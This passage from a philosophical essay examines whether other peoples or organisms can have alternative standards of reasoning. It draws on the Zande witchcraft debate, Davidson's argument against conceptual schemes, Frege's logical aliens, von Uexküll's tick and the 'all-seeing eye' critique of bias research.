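Evans-Pritchard's reports support this. He says that nobody asked the oracle whether a man was a witch, only whether his witchcraft was making a particular person ill at the time. In the book, he adds that a Zande might well be a witch himself and certainly had witches among his neighbours. A complete list of witches would have been no use to anyone. When the oracle did name someone, the man named settled the matter by saying he was sorry and hadn't known, and blowing water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill.

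Winch borrowed a comparison from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who described a game in which whoever starts can always win by a simple trick that nobody has noticed. Once someone points out the trick, the players lose interest because there is no longer any contest. But the Azande didn't lose interest in witchcraft when Evans-Pritchard pointed out the contradiction. Winch took this as a sign that their beliefs about witchcraft had a different purpose from the one Evans-Pritchard supposed. He suggested that their rites expressed an acceptance that much in life is beyond anyone's control, and gave people a way to carry on after misfortune and resentment.

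This is a claim about standards of reasoning as well as about magic. Lukes explains in *Synopsis of Winch* that Winch denied that a community can count anything it likes as true or reasonable. Winch accepted that beliefs must be checkable against something independent of them and that every form of reasoning must require consistency. But he held that we can't know what *counts* as consistency for a people until we look at how they live.

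Winch explains why the Azande ignored the argument about clans, but he makes their practice sound less concerned with results than it was. Evans-Pritchard reported that they insisted on proof that magic worked before using it. Their magic usually seemed to work because they used it for things that were likely to happen anyway, such as rain in the rainy season. And Prince Gangura took his visitor's question as a fair criticism rather than as out of place.

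### MacIntyre, Lukes and Hollis

Alasdair MacIntyre, whom Winch was also criticising, held that we can't explain why a society accepts certain standards without asking whether they really are rational. His example was Aboriginal Australians who carried a stick or stone and treated it as their soul. MacIntyre thought we could describe the rules for talking about such an object and still find the idea incoherent. Winch replied that MacIntyre was using "intelligible" in two senses, since he wanted to make intelligible to us why people find an unintelligible practice intelligible. Dennis and Rooke side with Winch, and ask why we ought to criticise a practice just because we can.

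They are right that criticism often doesn't help us learn how a practice works. But MacIntyre later gave a better argument. Suppose a Zande says there are witches and a sceptic says there are none. If the sceptic's sentence doesn't deny what the Zande said, they are using "witch" in different senses and we have translated badly. To understand the Azande as believing in witches, then, we must be able to disagree with them. This shows that they could be wrong about witches, but not that they reasoned badly.

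In a 1967 paper, Steven Lukes distinguished standards of reasoning that depend on context, such as what a community accepts as good evidence of guilt, from standards that every community with a language must share. The shared standards include a distinction between truth and falsehood and some basic logic, without which nobody could assert or deny anything. Martin Hollis argued that translators have to start with a "bridgehead" of simple remarks about things in plain view, and assume that the speakers are right and consistent about these. Translators can work out what people say about witches only after they know what those people say about cows and rain.

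People who share a bridgehead can still disagree a great deal. *Why There Is No Problem of Cultural Relativism* describes two women at a lunch counter. One thinks everything is mental, and the other thinks everything is physical. When the first drops her spoon, the second catches it. They disagree about what a spoon ultimately is, but neither tries to eat it or pass her hand through it.

The sociologists Barry Barnes and David Bloor objected that the bridgehead can't rest on "the laws of logic", because logicians disagree about what those laws are. French, who works on logics that tolerate contradictions, accepts this but points out that it doesn't establish relativism. If the same unusual logic suited both Zande witchcraft and parts of European physics, the two cultures would have more in common than they had seemed to.

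Winch and his critics are closer here than they seem. The bridgehead requires that speakers not affirm and deny, at the same time and in the same sense, that it is raining. The Azande declined to follow up everything their beliefs imply, which the bridgehead allows. Lukes and Hollis therefore give us reason to expect some shared logic, but no reason to call the Azande irrational.

### Missing premises or a different logic

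The argument about clans is invalid as it stands. If witches always pass the substance to their sons, then a witch's sons and grandsons are witches, but his father, brothers and cousins may not be, because he might be the first witch in his line. To reach the whole clan, the argument also needs the premise that a man can get the substance only from his father. We can then trace the substance back to the clan's founder and down to all his descendants. The Azande may have believed this premise too, but the gap is a reminder that the observer put the argument together.

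The Azande also had ways to reject the argument's stated premises. According to Evans-Pritchard, some said that the substance could lie "cool" and inactive in a person, and others that only very close relatives inherited it. The philosophers Merrilee Salmon and Timm Triplett both conclude that the Azande were using ordinary logic, rejecting a premise because they found the conclusion unacceptable. Richard Jennings replies that these were excuses made by individuals and not part of established Zande thought, which avoided the problem. French finds it implausible that people would have one logic in private and another as a community.

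The best evidence for Salmon and Triplett may be another defence that Evans-Pritchard recorded. The family of a proven witch sometimes said that he was a bastard and so not really of their clan. They seem to have reasoned that if he were of their clan, they would be witches too, and since they were not witches, he was not of their clan. This reasoning uses the same inference that the Azande supposedly failed to accept.

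*Zande Sorites* (2014) offers another explanation, that the clan argument is a disguised sorites, the ancient puzzle about heaps. Taking one grain of sand from a heap seems to leave a heap, but doing this enough times leaves a single grain. People who accept each step and reject the end result aren't using an exotic logic. Similarly, someone might accept that witchcraft passes to a witch's near kin, and to their near kin, without agreeing that it reaches a twentieth cousin.

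In 1975, David Cooper proposed a different logic for the Azande, the three-valued system of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, in which a statement can be true (1), false (0) or indeterminate (½). The value of "not A" is 1 minus the value of A, and the value of "A and B" is the lower of the two. If "all Azande are witches" has the value ½, then so do its denial and the contradiction that joins them, so the contradiction is no longer simply false. Cooper thought that the Azande treated the inheritance of witchcraft as untestable and therefore indeterminate, which would explain their lack of interest in the contradiction.

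Salmon's reply refutes this version. Because of the post-mortem examinations, the Azande took "not all Azande are witches" to be true. That statement therefore has the value 1, its opposite has the value 0, and the contradiction is false, just as in ordinary logic.

French's own proposal explains the case by the kind of belief involved, not by a different logic. The Azande told Evans-Pritchard that they didn't really know how witchcraft worked, and that an older man or a witch-doctor might. French compares this to the way most people believe in electricity. They have a rough picture that they trust for everyday purposes, and they expect an expert to be able to complete it. Incomplete beliefs can conflict without causing practical trouble. Jennings similarly argues that being told it is raining and not raining is a problem because we can't both take an umbrella and leave it at home. The Azande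 rejected contradictory verdicts from the oracle, which they had to act on, but did not try to resolve the contradiction in their theory of how witchcraft is inherited.

The philosopher Charles Taylor accepted that a suitable theory might remove the contradictions, but thought the real difference was that the Azande had no interest in producing one. He took this as a reason to call them less rational. Johnston, in *Theory, Rationality, and Relativism*, objects that Taylor takes Western science as his model of what a theory is. She adds that people sensibly contradict themselves every day, such as by saying that a woman does and doesn't love someone. That example is weak, because the speaker usually means that she loves him in one way but not in another. But Johnston is right that a lack of interest in theory is a poor test of reasoning, since few people who use electricity want to study how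 it works.

### The healer who spoke to the bark

Epstein (2010), in *The Diviner and the Scientist*, thinks the whole debate confused reasoning with rationality. Reasoning means drawing inferences, whereas rationality means forming beliefs or choosing actions as one should, which may involve no inference, as when someone believes what they see. Two people could therefore reason the same way and be subject to different standards of rationality, or the reverse.

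One of his examples is a Zande healer whom Evans-Pritchard watched treating a boy for snakebite. The healer chewed some bark and grass, gave the rest to the boy, made cuts in his foot and sucked at them. Before long he belched and announced that the boy would recover. When Evans-Pritchard asked why he had chewed the medicine himself, the healer said that it would protect him from an accusation of poisoning if the boy died, and that he had told the bark to make him belch if the boy was going to live.

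It is hard to tell what inference a diviner is making. Epstein considers the diviners of Shang dynasty China, who heated a tortoise shell or an animal's shoulder blade and read the cracks. Suppose one of them looks at a shell and says that the king should not hunt tomorrow. He may silently assume that a crack of this shape means bad hunting, and draw the conclusion by ordinary logic. He may have a special rule for inferring advice directly from cracks. Or he may just see the warning in the shell, as we see anger in a face. His words and behaviour could be the same in each case. If he is relying on a silent assumption, a critic disagrees with that assumption and not with his logic.

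Epstein therefore turns to standards of rationality, and finds that they depend heavily on context. It would be irrational for him to drink from the Charles River in Boston, because of chemical tests that other people have done and he knows nothing about. It was rational for the young son of the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras to believe that the earth is flat, since his father said so and had arguments for it. Even keeping contradictory beliefs can be rational if resolving the contradictions would take more time and effort than it was worth.

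Epstein thinks this makes it harder to show that the healer and an American doctor have different standards. Eating breakfast is rational for someone who wants to be alert and irrational for someone about to have a blood test that requires fasting. Nobody would say that these two people have different standards of rationality, because both follow the rule of taking effective and available means to one's ends. Formally, "rational" describes a relation between an action and an end. If we add the person's knowledge, resources and culture to the relation, one rule may cover both the healer and the doctor. Epstein calls this view liberal monism and regards it as the main obstacle to any theory of alternative standards.

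A monist who lets every feature of the situation adjust what is rational has to count everything anyone does as rational, while a pluralist who sees a new standard wherever the situation differs has to give Einstein one standard at 2:00 and another at 2:01. As a compromise, Epstein speaks of alternative standards only where what counts as rational stays fairly stable across many situations and then changes abruptly. He adds that how large the change has to be depends on the purposes of whoever is studying it.

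This is a sensible way to use the phrase, but it makes alternative standards less exciting. An anthropologist might count two standards where an economist counts one, even if they agree about everything the healer knew, wanted and did. Epstein also acknowledges that such standards might not be alternatives at all. If "rational" means one thing when said of the healer and another when said of the doctor, calling both rational doesn't make their standards rivals. He thinks the most interesting possibility is that different communities reason with different concepts, and he notes that Donald Davidson tried hard to rule this out.

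### Davidson's argument against conceptual schemes

A conceptual scheme is a system of categories through which people are said to organise their experience. According to conceptual relativism, people with different schemes may be unable to translate one another's thoughts, and what is real in one scheme may not be real in another. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that we can't make sense of this idea. He begins by observing that people who describe alien schemes do so in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Whorf, for example, used English to describe Hopi speakers' ways of thinking that English supposedly can't capture.

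He first identifies schemes with languages. People who speak different languages may still share a scheme if someone can translate between them. So people have different schemes only if translation fails, completely or in part.

Davidson first considers complete failure of translation. He believes, roughly, that if we can't translate some activity, we have no evidence that it is speech, but he thinks this needs an argument. It doesn't help to imagine that we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. We would have to know that the Saturnians were translating, and our only reason for thinking so would be our translation of what they told us.

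He then asks what would make an untranslatable activity a language. Defenders of schemes say that a language either organises or fits something, whether the world or experience. But we can organise only what already has parts. Someone can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but would be baffled if asked to leave them alone and organise the closet itself. If a language organises the same kinds of things as ours, including experiences such as stubbing a toe, it will be enough like ours for us to translate much of it.

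Davidson argues that "fitting" also fails to explain what an alternative scheme would be. A theory that fits all possible evidence is, he says, a true theory, so an alternative scheme would be one that is "largely true but not translatable". He denies that we understand truth well enough, apart from translation, to make sense of this. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to contain a line like the one about "Es regnet" for every sentence, with the second half translating the first. Davidson takes this requirement to express our best understanding of truth.

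For partial failure of translation, Davidson relies on the need for charity in interpretation. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (The two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands.) If she has good eyesight and a clear view, she probably uses "yawl" for what we call a ketch, but we can tell this only because we agree with her about boats, masts and much else. Davidson also says that when others think differently from us, no principle or evidence can force us to decide whether they have different beliefs or different concepts.

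Davidson concludes that we could never have good grounds for saying that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically unlike ours. He doesn't conclude that everyone shares one conceptual scheme, because he thinks that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either.

Davidson's argument is about concepts and beliefs, but it extends naturally to rules of reasoning. To say that strangers reason by a radically different logic, we would have to know which of their words mean "not", "and" and "if", and we identify those words partly by the inferences they support. Smaller differences remain possible. Intuitionist mathematicians reject some proofs that their colleagues accept, and the two groups can discuss this because they agree about most other proofs. They may disagree about logic, or they may mean different things by "not", and Davidson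 thinks that kind of question may have no answer.

### What we could not recognise and what could not exist

Davidson's argument is weakest on complete failure of translation. Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, points out that a scheme might relate to the world in some way other than organising or fitting it. Davidson's use of Tarski is also doubtful. To state a theory of truth for a language in English, we need English translations of its sentences, but sentences we couldn't translate might still be true. Nor do we always need a translation to recognise a language. Archaeologists knew that the Linear B tablets from Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece were writing for about fifty years before Michael Ventris deciphered them in 1952. Davidson could reply that they already had good reason to expect a translation, but they still had evidence that it was writing before anyone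 could read it.

Goldberg thinks Davidson doesn't need this part of the argument, because the argument about partial failure covers both cases. If we could never judge that anyone's concepts were radically different, we could never have evidence of an untranslatable language of either kind. But this is a conclusion about our evidence. An interpreter uses charity to make sense of someone. When she can't make any sense of them at all, she can't use it to determine whether there was nothing to understand or she was unable to understand it.

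Davidson needs another premise to get from "we could not recognise it" to "it could not exist". Goldberg finds it in Davidson's later writings, where Davidson says that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything a speaker means. If so, a language that no such interpreter could understand would have no meaning. The premise is plausible if the interpreter can have any abilities at all. But if she has to be human, the premise makes meaning depend on the limits of human intelligence, and it is hard to see why it should.

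Thomas Nagel pressed this objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Some people, he observes, have a permanent mental age of nine and can never understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism or Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof. We can imagine a whole species like this. We could translate their language into part of ours, but they could not translate all of ours into theirs. If the rest of us had never existed, there would still be truths about electromagnetism that this species could not conceive of, even though nobody would be there to state them.

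Nagel then asks us to take the place of the nine-year-olds. There might be beings who stand to us as we stand to the nine-year-olds, and who could correctly say that some things are beyond our understanding. Some things could be beyond our understanding even if no such beings existed. Nagel imagines one of the nine-year-olds taking up philosophy and wondering whether there are things his kind can never understand. The others might tell him he was talking nonsense, since he couldn't say what these things were, but we know he would be right.

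Davidson's paper leaves room for this case almost by accident. When he introduces complete and partial failures of translation, he sets aside possible asymmetries, in which one language translates into another but not the other way round. Nagel's example is such an asymmetry, and it is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that whatever we can't conceive of can't exist.

The story of the nine-year-olds is less effective as a defence of alternative standards of reasoning. The children lack some of our concepts, but nothing in the story suggests that they reject our logic or that we reject theirs. A child who can't follow Gödel's proof may still make simple inferences as Gödel did. But the story does show how easily an observer could misjudge someone else's reasoning. A nine-year-old watching a physicist might see her write marks on paper and then confidently predict that a radio will work.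 He could check the prediction, but he couldn't see why the marks supported it. If he took his own understanding as the limit of good reasoning, he would attribute her success to luck or magic.

### Logical aliens

In the introduction to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), the German logician Gottlob Frege attacked philosophers who took the laws of logic to describe how human minds happen to work. If these philosophers met beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours, Frege said, they could only report that one set of laws held for those beings and another for us. Frege himself would say that "we have here a hitherto unknown type of madness".

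Frege reasoned that the laws of logic concern what is true, not what people take to be true. If some beings rejected the law that everything is identical with itself, we could still ask whether they or we were right. He thought we can suppose that such beings exist, but not that they are right, so he rejected the idea of a second standard that is correct for them.

But it is not clear that Frege's beings are possible even as madmen. They would have to understand the law of identity to reject it, and it is hard to see how someone who consistently reasoned against it could understand it. *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, an essay by James Conant from the early 1990s, explores this problem. If the laws of logic are part of what makes something a thought, then beings who break all of them aren't thinking at all. On Conant's reading, Frege was drawn both to this view and to the view that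 illogical thought is possible, and couldn't reconcile them. Conant concludes that when we try to imagine illogical thought, we mistake a form of words for a description, and so haven't imagined anything that we could then declare impossible.

Wittgenstein's imagined wood sellers illustrate the difficulty. They price a pile of wood by the area of ground it covers, whatever its height. If we spread a small pile over more ground, they say there is now more wood and charge more for it. Barry Stroud argued in 1965 that this apparently simple alternative to our practice becomes less intelligible as we try to fill in the details. These people would apparently have to believe that a plank standing on its narrow edge turns into more wood when someone lays it flat. We would also want to know how they build a house, or decide how much a person can carry.

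We could make sense of the wood sellers by supposing that "more wood" is their phrase for "wood covering more ground", or that the price is a matter of custom. But then their logic would not be alien, since we could follow the same rules ourselves. If no such reading worked, we would have no grounds for saying that they were judging quantity. This is Davidson's argument on a smaller scale, and it seems right here. A rival standard has to give a different answer to the same question, and we need a good deal of agreement before we can tell that the question is the same.

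That rules out only aliens whose reasoning we understand well enough to see that it conflicts with ours at almost every point. It doesn't rule out beings whose thoughts we could interpret only in part, as the nine-year-olds could interpret ours, or not at all. If such beings built machines that worked and avoided dangers that we hadn't noticed, their success would give us some reason to believe that they were reasoning, even if we could never say how. We might be wrong about that, but we couldn't call them irrational, because we wouldn't have identified any faulty belief or inference of theirs.

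## How an organism's perceptual world limits the observer's verdict

Some real creatures live in a different world from ours. *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (von Uexküll, 2010), first published in German in 1934, begins with the example of a tick.

### The tick's three signals

After mating, a female tick climbs to the tip of a twig and waits. She has no eyes and, according to von Uexküll, can't hear. When a mammal passes below, the smell of butyric acid from its skin makes her let go. If she lands on hair, the impact sets her running about until she reaches a warm, bare patch, where she bores in and drinks. If she lands on something cold, she has missed her prey and climbs back up. In experiments that replaced skin with an artificial membrane, ticks drank any liquid behind it that was the right temperature.

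The tick's umwelt, the world as she can perceive it and act in it, contains three things to notice (the smell of the acid, the impact and the warmth) and three things to do (let go, run and bore). Von Uexküll joins them in a loop that he calls the functional cycle. A property of an object triggers an action, which changes the animal's relation to the object and so shuts off the original signal. Letting go replaces the smell with an impact. Running replaces the impact with warmth, which triggers the boring. The dog's colour plays no part in this cycle, so it is not in the tick's umwelt.

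Von Uexküll thought the tick benefited from such a poor world, because an animal with only three signals in a fixed order can act with certainty. He also held that every animal fits its umwelt equally well, so a tick is as well adapted as a dog even though it notices less. Some of his conclusions go too far. A zoological institute in Rostock had kept unfed ticks alive for eighteen years, and he inferred from this that time stands still for a waiting tick, and then that there is no time without a living subject. But the zoologists could count eighteen years only because time had passed whether or not the ticks noticed.

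Von Uexküll distinguishes an animal's umwelt from its surroundings, which are what an observer sees around it. He says these surroundings are our own umwelt. An observer who remarks that the tick ignores the dog's colour is therefore comparing one perceptual world with another. The comparison is unequal because we can include the tick's signals in our description of the dog, but the tick can't take account of ours. Chemists can measure butyric acid, for example, and von Uexküll mentions telescopes and microphones as tools that extend human perception.

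Our description of a tick's perceptual world may still be wrong. Biologists now trap ticks with dry ice, which gives off carbon dioxide, a gas that animals breathe out. Von Uexküll's list of the cues a tick responds to doesn't include carbon dioxide. An observer who relied on his list would see a tick crawling towards a cold, odourless lump and might well call this senseless.

### Maturana's observer

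The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana defined a system's cognitive domain as the range of interactions in which it can act to maintain itself. For Maturana, to know something is to act effectively in this domain, which doesn't require an inner picture of the world that might be true or false. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has a cognitive domain, whatever we decide about its perceptions.

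Maturana (1988), in *Reality*, repeats a sentence from his earlier work, that everything said is said by an observer. Part of this is obvious, since living people make descriptions in language, and each description depends on the describer's abilities and interests. He makes a bolder claim with the example of a trout that leaps at a feathered hook. Until the hook catches, the trout's experience is just that of catching a fly. It becomes an illusion only in light of the later experience of being hooked. The angler knew about the hook all along, but that made no difference to the trout. Maturana thinks we are in the same position, as when a driver sees an overtaking car appear from nowhere and only afterwards explains that it was in the blind spot.

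He concludes from this that observers have no basis for claims about things that exist independently of what observers do. He says that two people who give mutually exclusive explanations are operating in different but equally legitimate domains of reality.

The trout example doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It may be impossible to tell from an experience alone whether it is a perception or an illusion, but this is a reason to compare it with other experiences, as the trout does too late. The story also makes no sense unless there really was a hook. And if people who seem to contradict each other are always describing different realities, they don't actually disagree. MacIntyre found this difficulty in the case of the Zande and the sceptic about witches.

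### Whose error is the bite?

Suppose an experimenter stretches a membrane over warm water and dabs it with butyric acid. The tick drops, bores through it and fills up with water. The table compares this with three other cases, assuming von Uexküll's list of signals is complete.

| Below the twig | What the tick can detect | What she does | What happens to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | Acid, then hair, then warmth | Drops, runs, bores | Gets blood and can lay eggs |
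| A cold stone dabbed with acid | Acid, then cold | Drops, climbs back up | Loses some time |
| A warm, wet membrane dabbed with acid | Acid, then warmth | Drops, bores, drinks | Gets no blood |
| A dog washed free of acid | Nothing | Stays where she is | Misses a meal |

Landing on the stone is the only error that the tick can detect and correct. At the membrane, she senses everything that marks prey in her umwelt, and she cannot tell water from blood. On von Uexküll's account, she has therefore responded correctly to her own world. But he also says that a tick on a cold object has *missed*, so he judges the whole sequence by whether it leads to a meal and eggs. By that standard, biting the membrane is also a failure.

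Maturana would answer that it is the experimenter who calls this an error, by comparing the membrane with a dog. The tick has no later experience, like the trout's on the hook, that would make her drink of water an illusion. Maturana's concept of a cognitive domain does let the observer test whether an action helps the system maintain itself. But this test is awkward to apply here, because the tick lays her eggs and dies after a successful blood meal.

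The tick failed, since she got no blood, but it doesn't follow that she did anything wrong. In the terms used earlier, her behaviour lacks correspondence, but nobody has found any incoherence in it, and if ticks don't reason at all, they are arational. If the experimenter says that she *ought* to have noticed the water, he is mistaken, because he is holding her to a distinction she cannot make.

### The all-seeing eye

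Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2016), in *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, bring a similar complaint against research on human judgement. Their main targets are Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of bounded rationality, and Daniel Kahneman, who made the study of cognitive biases famous. Their argument goes like this:

1. To call a judgement biased, a scientist needs a benchmark, such as the right answer or the best option.
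2. The benchmark is the scientist's own description of the environment.
3. What a creature perceives depends on its species and on what it is looking for, so there is no single correct way to perceive an environment.
4. So the scientist's description is one view among many, and not a neutral benchmark.
5. So a gap between a subject's answer and the scientist's does not by itself show that the subject is biased.

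Felin and colleagues use the term "all-seeing eye" for the assumption that somebody, usually the scientist, can see the environment completely and as it really is. Economists had assumed that people know everything relevant to their choices. According to Felin and colleagues, Simon and Kahneman rejected this assumption but implicitly gave the same omniscience to the researcher.

They support the third premise with examples from biology. A tree is a nesting place for one species, food for another and an obstacle for a third. If a child carried a pet bee around throughout childhood, the two would be exposed to the same things, but the bee wouldn't learn to talk and the child wouldn't learn to navigate like a bee. Human eyes respond to wavelengths between about 390 and 700 nanometres, and nobody calls us biased for not seeing ultraviolet.

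On this premise, perception also depends on what the perceiver is looking for. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people counted the passes in a film of a basketball game, and many failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the players. Kahneman took this to show that we can be blind to the obvious. Felin and colleagues reply that the gorilla is obvious only to someone who isn't counting, and that missing it was a success given the task. The viewers could equally have missed the two large letter S's painted on the wall.

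This is a good reason not to blame the viewers, but it doesn't establish the fourth step. A description can leave out almost everything and still be right about what it includes. To show that a viewer missed the gorilla, the experimenters only needed to know that it was in the film. That fact doesn't explain why the viewer should have been looking for gorillas.

### The railway lines and the grey squares

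Felin and colleagues try to show that even standard visual illusions aren't errors. In one version of the Ponzo illusion, two white lines of equal length lie across a picture of a railway track running into the distance, and the upper line looks longer. Kahneman discusses a similar picture and says that people are asked about length on the page but answer with an impression of size in three dimensions.

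The two white lines are the same length on the page, but the upper one is twice as long in the scene. Suppose the wooden sleepers under the rails are all 2.5 metres long, and the picture shows a near one as 10 centimetres wide and a distant one as 5. A white line 7 centimetres long crosses each. If the lines were objects lying on the track, the near one would be 7/10 of a sleeper, or 1.75 metres, and the far one 7/5 of a sleeper, or 3.5 metres. Felin and colleagues make the same point with the rails, which a viewer can correctly describe as meeting on the page or as staying the same distance apart on the railway. In their view, the picture raises conflicting questions about the page and the scene, and the experimenter counts only one answer as correct.

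The other example is a picture of two small grey squares that send the same amount of light to the eye but look different because one has a dark surround and the other a light one. Kahneman used it to show that perceived brightness depends on context, but he did not go as far as calling it an illusion. Felin and colleagues object to the idea that there is a true brightness that people can get wrong. The light that reaches us from a surface depends on how much light falls on it, how much of that light it reflects, and what lies between the surface and the eye.

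In clear air, the light a surface sends to the eye is roughly the light falling on it multiplied by the fraction it reflects. A dark card that reflects 20% of the light, under a lamp giving 500 units, sends out 100 units. A white card that reflects 80%, in a shadow where only 125 units fall, also sends out 100. A visual system that treated the cards as equal would be right about the light but wrong about the cards themselves, which are usually what we need to know about. Ours uses context to tell them apart, and this usually works.

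Felin and colleagues go further and say that nobody can measure colour or luminance objectively. This is partly right, because the definition of luminance weights each wavelength by the sensitivity of human eyes, so a luminance meter is calibrated to an average human eye. But if the two squares are printed in the same ink, on the same paper and under the same lamp, they reflect the same light at every wavelength. Any instrument sensitive enough to compare them would show this, whatever species built it.

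In both examples, humans are judging other humans, so differences between species play no part. The subject and the scientist disagree about which question the subject should be answering. Both can check the scientist's benchmark, because a subject who lays a ruler on the white lines, or covers the surrounds of the grey squares with card, gets the scientist's result. But the subject may fairly say that the benchmark answers a question she hadn't understood.

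### The case against Simon and Gigerenzer

Felin and colleagues' criticism of Simon and Gigerenzer is surprising, since Simon attacked the economists' all-knowing agent and Gigerenzer has spent decades defending people against charges of bias. They criticize Simon for how he pictured an organism. It looks for food on a surface, sees only a circle around itself, and settles for something good enough, while the theorist has a map of the whole surface with the food marked on it. Simon's organism sees only part of what is there, but it copies that part accurately, like a camera with a narrow lens. He also thought that one account could cover ants, people and computers, because most of the complexity in their behaviour comes from the environment. Felin and colleagues think this leaves out the organism's own nature, which determines what counts as food.

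Gigerenzer studies when simple rules of thumb, or heuristics, work well in a given environment. Felin and colleagues agree with him that illusions don't show that people are irrational. But they accuse him of assuming that organisms gradually learn what their environment is really like, so that an illusion is a temporary mismatch between how an organism represents the world and how the world is.

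### The commentaries and the reply

*Mind, rationality, and cognition* (Chater, Felin and colleagues, 2017) collects seven commentaries and a reply. In the commentary most useful here, Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford distinguish two ways of using rationality to explain behaviour. A functional explanation starts from a task defined outside the system, as when we explain the heart by its job of pumping blood. An equilibrium explanation concerns whether the agent's own beliefs, preferences and actions fit together. Chater and Oaksford think that the all-seeing-eye objection can affect only functional explanations, and that it is no more serious there than in the rest of biology.

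Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk, and milk to coffee. If she has a coffee, she will pay a little to swap it for milk, pay again to swap the milk for tea, and pay again to swap the tea for coffee. She ends up with the drink she began with and less money. Chater and Oaksford say we don't need to know anything about the outside world to find this fault in her preferences.

In their reply, Felin and colleagues criticize economists who assume that markets are in equilibrium, and so suppose that nobody ever finds a $500 bill on the pavement because someone would already have picked it up. This assumes that people have spotted every opportunity, but Felin and colleagues argue that nobody could even list all the uses of an object. That may be a fair criticism of some economics, but it doesn't answer the commentary, because the coffee drinker loses money however many uses coffee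 has.

Perception also affects judgements of coherence because an observer must know which options the chooser treats as the same before calling its choices inconsistent. Bees see ultraviolet, so they may distinguish between two flowers that look identically yellow to us. Suppose a bee chooses a yellow flower over a white one in the morning, and a white one over a yellow one in the afternoon. An observer may think its preference has reversed when the two yellow flowers actually had different ultraviolet patterns, which an ultraviolet photograph would reveal.

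Keith Stanovich says that nothing important about rationality depends on theories of vision. Kahneman used illusions as illustrations, and the evidence on reasoning errors would be the same without them. Stanovich adds that most subjects, when shown the rule they have broken, accept it. If so, those subjects share the scientist's benchmark. Barry Schwartz, who largely agrees with Felin and colleagues, cites contrary evidence from a study by Deborah Frisch. She showed people two versions of a problem that they had answered differently, and most insisted that the versions were different.

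Stanovich also accuses Felin and colleagues of being Panglossians, people who explain away every apparent error. They accept the label and defend themselves with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A scientist could declare it rational to offer $1 and to accept any offer, but they say that in some cultures it may be rational to offer more than half and to reject anything less. This reply is weak because the scientist's rule assumes that the players want only money, while Stanovich had in mind rules that people with any aims might accept, such as giving the same answer to the same question when it is worded differently.

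Gigerenzer denies that his programme needs an "all-seeing eye". His example is a set of shaded dots on a page. Dots that are darker at the top look like hollows, dots that are darker at the bottom look like bumps, and turning the page upside down swaps them. On his account, the brain assumes a three-dimensional world lit from above by a single source. This rule works nearly everywhere but fails on a flat drawing. Gigerenzer calls a heuristic ecologically rational when it suits the environment in this way, and by "environment" he means the world as the organism experiences it, much as von Uexküll did. He says that perception has to be useful but needn't be accurate.

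In a joint commentary, Samuel Nordli, Peter Todd and Gigerenzer add that Simon was interested in situations where nobody, including the researcher, can calculate the best choice. They also describe an ant that can't measure a possible nest site directly. It lays a scent trail of fixed length, walks around inside a second time, and notes how often it crosses the trail. If the ant wanders at random, the number of crossings is roughly 2*L*₁*L*₂/(π*A*), where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the lengths of the two walks and *A* is the floor area. Halving the area therefore doubles the number of crossings, so the ant can judge the size of the site without perceiving area.

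To find out how well this method works, researchers have to measure the nest. The study of heuristics therefore does rely on the researcher's description of the environment, as Felin and colleagues allege, but here that description requires only a ruler.

In the reply, they shift their attack to cues, the pieces of information that heuristics use. They count 92 uses of the word in one review of the field, and complain that the theory never explains why an organism treats one thing as a cue and ignores another. The philosopher Karl Popper once told an audience simply to observe, and remarked that they would want to know *what* to observe. Similarly, detectives at a murder scene could collect cigar butts, wine stains and text messages forever if they had no theory about who did it. Von Uexküll called what directs an animal's search a *Suchbild*, or search image. This may show that the theory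 of heuristics is incomplete, but failing to explain where cues come from doesn't amount to claiming to see everything.

David Funder's objection is the sharpest. He argues that a detached observer can watch first for the passes and then for the gorilla, and so see more than viewers who watched for only one. Felin and colleagues must have done this, or they couldn't have listed what the viewers missed. Funder fears that their view leads to "alternative facts", and borrows the psychologist Gordon Allport's warning that if stars were only ideas in astronomers' minds, astronomy would be the study of how astronomers think.

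Felin and colleagues answer that they believe in objective facts, but think any scene contains too many of them to yield one true account. On their view, a bump between two players in the film might be bullying, flirting or an accident, and surveying witnesses would not settle the matter. But this concedes most of Funder's point. If countless things are objectively true of the film, one of them is that someone in a gorilla suit walked through it. Learning more about the two players would also resolve the ambiguity of the bump.

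The physiologist Denis Noble supports the original paper and compares it with his own view that no level of biological organisation, such as the genes, has a privileged role in causing what happens at the others. Schwartz is sympathetic to the paper but raises a difficulty. Von Uexküll wrote about worlds shared by all members of a species, so every hungry squirrel sees much the same park, whereas Felin and colleagues also want to include each person's own questions, theories and experience. An ethologist can work out what squirrels notice and use it to judge the next squirrel, but there may be no comparable rule for judging people.

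### Icons on a screen

Felin and colleagues also rely on the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman's interface theory of perception, which holds that what we perceive resembles the world no more than icons on a computer screen resemble the workings of the machine. A file with a blue icon isn't itself blue. The icons are useful because they hide the circuits, and Hoffman thinks evolution has given each species a set of perceptions that guides its behaviour in the same way.

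A less accurate perception can be more useful. Suppose an animal meets water with salt levels from 1 to 10, all equally common, and can safely drink only at levels 4 to 7. It can perceive the water in only two ways. If they are "low" (1 to 5) and "high" (6 to 10), two of the five levels in each group are safe, so its perceptions don't help it decide whether to drink. If they are "good" (4 to 7) and "bad" (everything else), it will always choose correctly. Natural selection would favour an animal with the second pair of perceptions, although the first pair gives a better estimate of the salt level.

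But the second animal still perceives a fact about the level, since its "good" reliably indicates that the level is between 4 and 7. The example shows that evolution may select *which* facts an animal perceives, but it doesn't show that the animal perceives none.

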